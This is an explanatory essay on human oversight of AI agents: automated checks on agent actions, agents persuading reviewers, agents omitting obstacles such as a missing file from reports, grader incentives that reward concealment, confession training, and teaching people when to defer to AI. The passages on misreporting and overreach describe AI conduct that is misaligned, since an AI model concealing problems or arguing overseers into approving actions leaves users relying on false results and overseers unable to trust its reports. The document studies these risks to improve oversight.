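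The best kind of help may also differ between people. Modiste, a tool described in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, learns which form of support works best for each person by modelling that person's errors. Measuring those errors requires knowing the correct answers, so a bank could use this approach more easily than a moderation platform.

### Explanations that persuade wrongly

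A user who cannot read code needs someone to explain what a command will do. If the agent explains it, the user depends on the same system whose judgement is in question. An agent that has misunderstood a request may give a clear and sincere explanation based on the misunderstanding.

Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the automated check in auto mode because an agent might otherwise argue, for example, that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. When Anthropic also gave the check the agent's messages and tool output, it did worse on cases where agents had overreached. Anthropic added both at once, so this result does not show how much harm the explanations alone did. A version that received only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

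Hiding the context also limits what the check can detect. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the check cannot distinguish a job number the agent found in a query from one it invented. Anthropic accepts this limit because reading tool output would expose the check to any instructions an attacker had hidden there.

Human reviewers cannot simply follow the same rule, because without an explanation many users would have only a command they do not understand. But reviewers could get the facts separately from the agent's argument. For the branch deletion, ordinary software could list the affected branches, who last changed each one and whether another copy exists, and show this next to the user's original request. The agent's reasons could come after the user has formed a view, as in the spinal pilot.

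Sharma's fraud agent listed the right evidence for one payment but reached the wrong verdict. An investigator who saw the evidence before the agent's verdict might have reached the right conclusion independently.

Separating facts from argument works less well if the agent chooses the facts, since it can persuade by leaving some out. Requiring the same fields for every deletion would reduce that risk. The wording of questions also matters, because "Shall I finish the clean-up you asked for?" encourages a yes, while "Did you mean the remote branches too?" makes the uncertainty clear. Anthropic tested explanations on a classifier, and people might be easier or harder to persuade than a classifier.

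### Obstacles that agents leave out

Reviewers who can challenge a bad argument may still not notice a missing fact. Suppose an agent has to add up sales from twelve files and cannot find one. If it reports the total of the other eleven without mentioning the missing file, the user sees a finished job and has no reason to check it.

OpenAI reported a problem of this kind in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Such instructions are easy to add, but they help only in products that include them.

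Training could address the problem more generally if agents scored better by disclosing problems than by concealing them. Suppose a grader deducts 0.2 points when an agent reports a missing file, and a full point when it discovers that the agent concealed one. If the grader discovers one concealed problem in ten, an agent loses 0.1 points on average by concealing and 0.2 by disclosing, so training favours concealment. A developer could reverse the incentive by removing files on purpose, because the grader would then know what each report should mention and could catch every omission. The grader would also need to penalise trivial disclosures, or the agent might bury the missing file in a long list of minor difficulties.

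In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Thinking to follow its answer with an account of how well it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded this account only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer. When the model lied or omitted a shortcoming in its answer, it often admitted this in the account, and training made the account modestly more honest. For a missing sales file, such an account would help only if it reached the user before they relied on the total.

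### Cases that teach

A good escalation can also improve later decisions. If the user replies that remote branches are always off limits, the agent can apply that rule the next time without asking. It is harder to generalise from an approval. Some of the dangerous actions that Anthropic's check missed resembled one the user had approved earlier, and the check wrongly treated that approval as covering them too.

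Reviewers can also learn from individual cases, especially cases chosen to teach them. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a way to choose examples that show people when to rely on an AI. They assume that a person facing a new case remembers similar examples and does what those examples taught, either trusting the AI or deciding alone. If no example is similar enough, they assume the person relies on their initial beliefs about the AI.

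Starting with none, the method adds one example at a time, choosing the one that would most reduce the combined errors of the person and the AI. With each example, it adds a region of similar cases to which the lesson applies. This requires an estimate of where the person and the AI each make mistakes. In simulations with 30 examples, the learner's accuracy was 6.4 percentage points below the best possible. Without information about the person's errors, the gap was 13.5 points.

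Teaching each example takes four steps. The person answers a question, then sees the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next, they see two contrasting cases that show where the lesson stops applying, along with words typical of the region. Finally, they write down a rule, such as "the AI is bad at questions about football".

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method with questions about Wikipedia passages. Their simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty online workers studied nine examples and then took a 15-question test. For each question, they could write an answer or let the AI answer, without seeing what it would say. Another 50 received no teaching but could see the AI's answer before choosing. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the final answers matched the correct ones.

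| | With teaching | Without teaching |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

Teaching helped people recognise when to answer for themselves but not when to leave a question to the AI. The overall scores were nearly equal, although the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. The half of the taught workers who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Better readers may have been more likely to find the rules and to answer the questions correctly, so the lessons may not explain the whole gap. A real AI's mistakes would be harder to summarise by topic.

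Mozannar and colleagues taught people before the main task began, and did not expect feedback to be possible once a system was in use. Feedback is often possible in fraud review, so a bank could add teaching cases to the live queue. Suppose investigators in setting A use 20 of their 1,000 daily checks for past payments that show where the model goes wrong, and drop the 20 alerts with the lowest scores. About one in 16 of the payments that only setting A flags is fraudulent, so the bank would miss at most about 1.25 more frauds a day, a loss of $125. If investigators wrongly release 15 of the frauds they review each day, teaching would have to prevent about one in twelve of those mistakes to make up for that loss.

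Two existing practices partly resemble showing investigators examples of the model's mistakes in their daily work. Airport screeners get immediate feedback on the weapons that threat image projection adds to X-ray images of real bags, but those cases do not teach them where an automated classifier fails. Carcillo and colleagues put random and uncertain payments into a simulated fraud queue, but they chose those cases to train the model. Neither practice shows whether seeing the model's mistakes would improve investigators' decisions.

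Teaching cases could also mislead investigators. If they saw 20 of the model's mistakes every day, they might think it much less reliable than it is and start to ignore accurate scores. To reduce this risk, the software could identify each teaching case after the investigator had decided it and show how common that kind of mistake is among all payments. The bank would need audit samples to estimate that figure.
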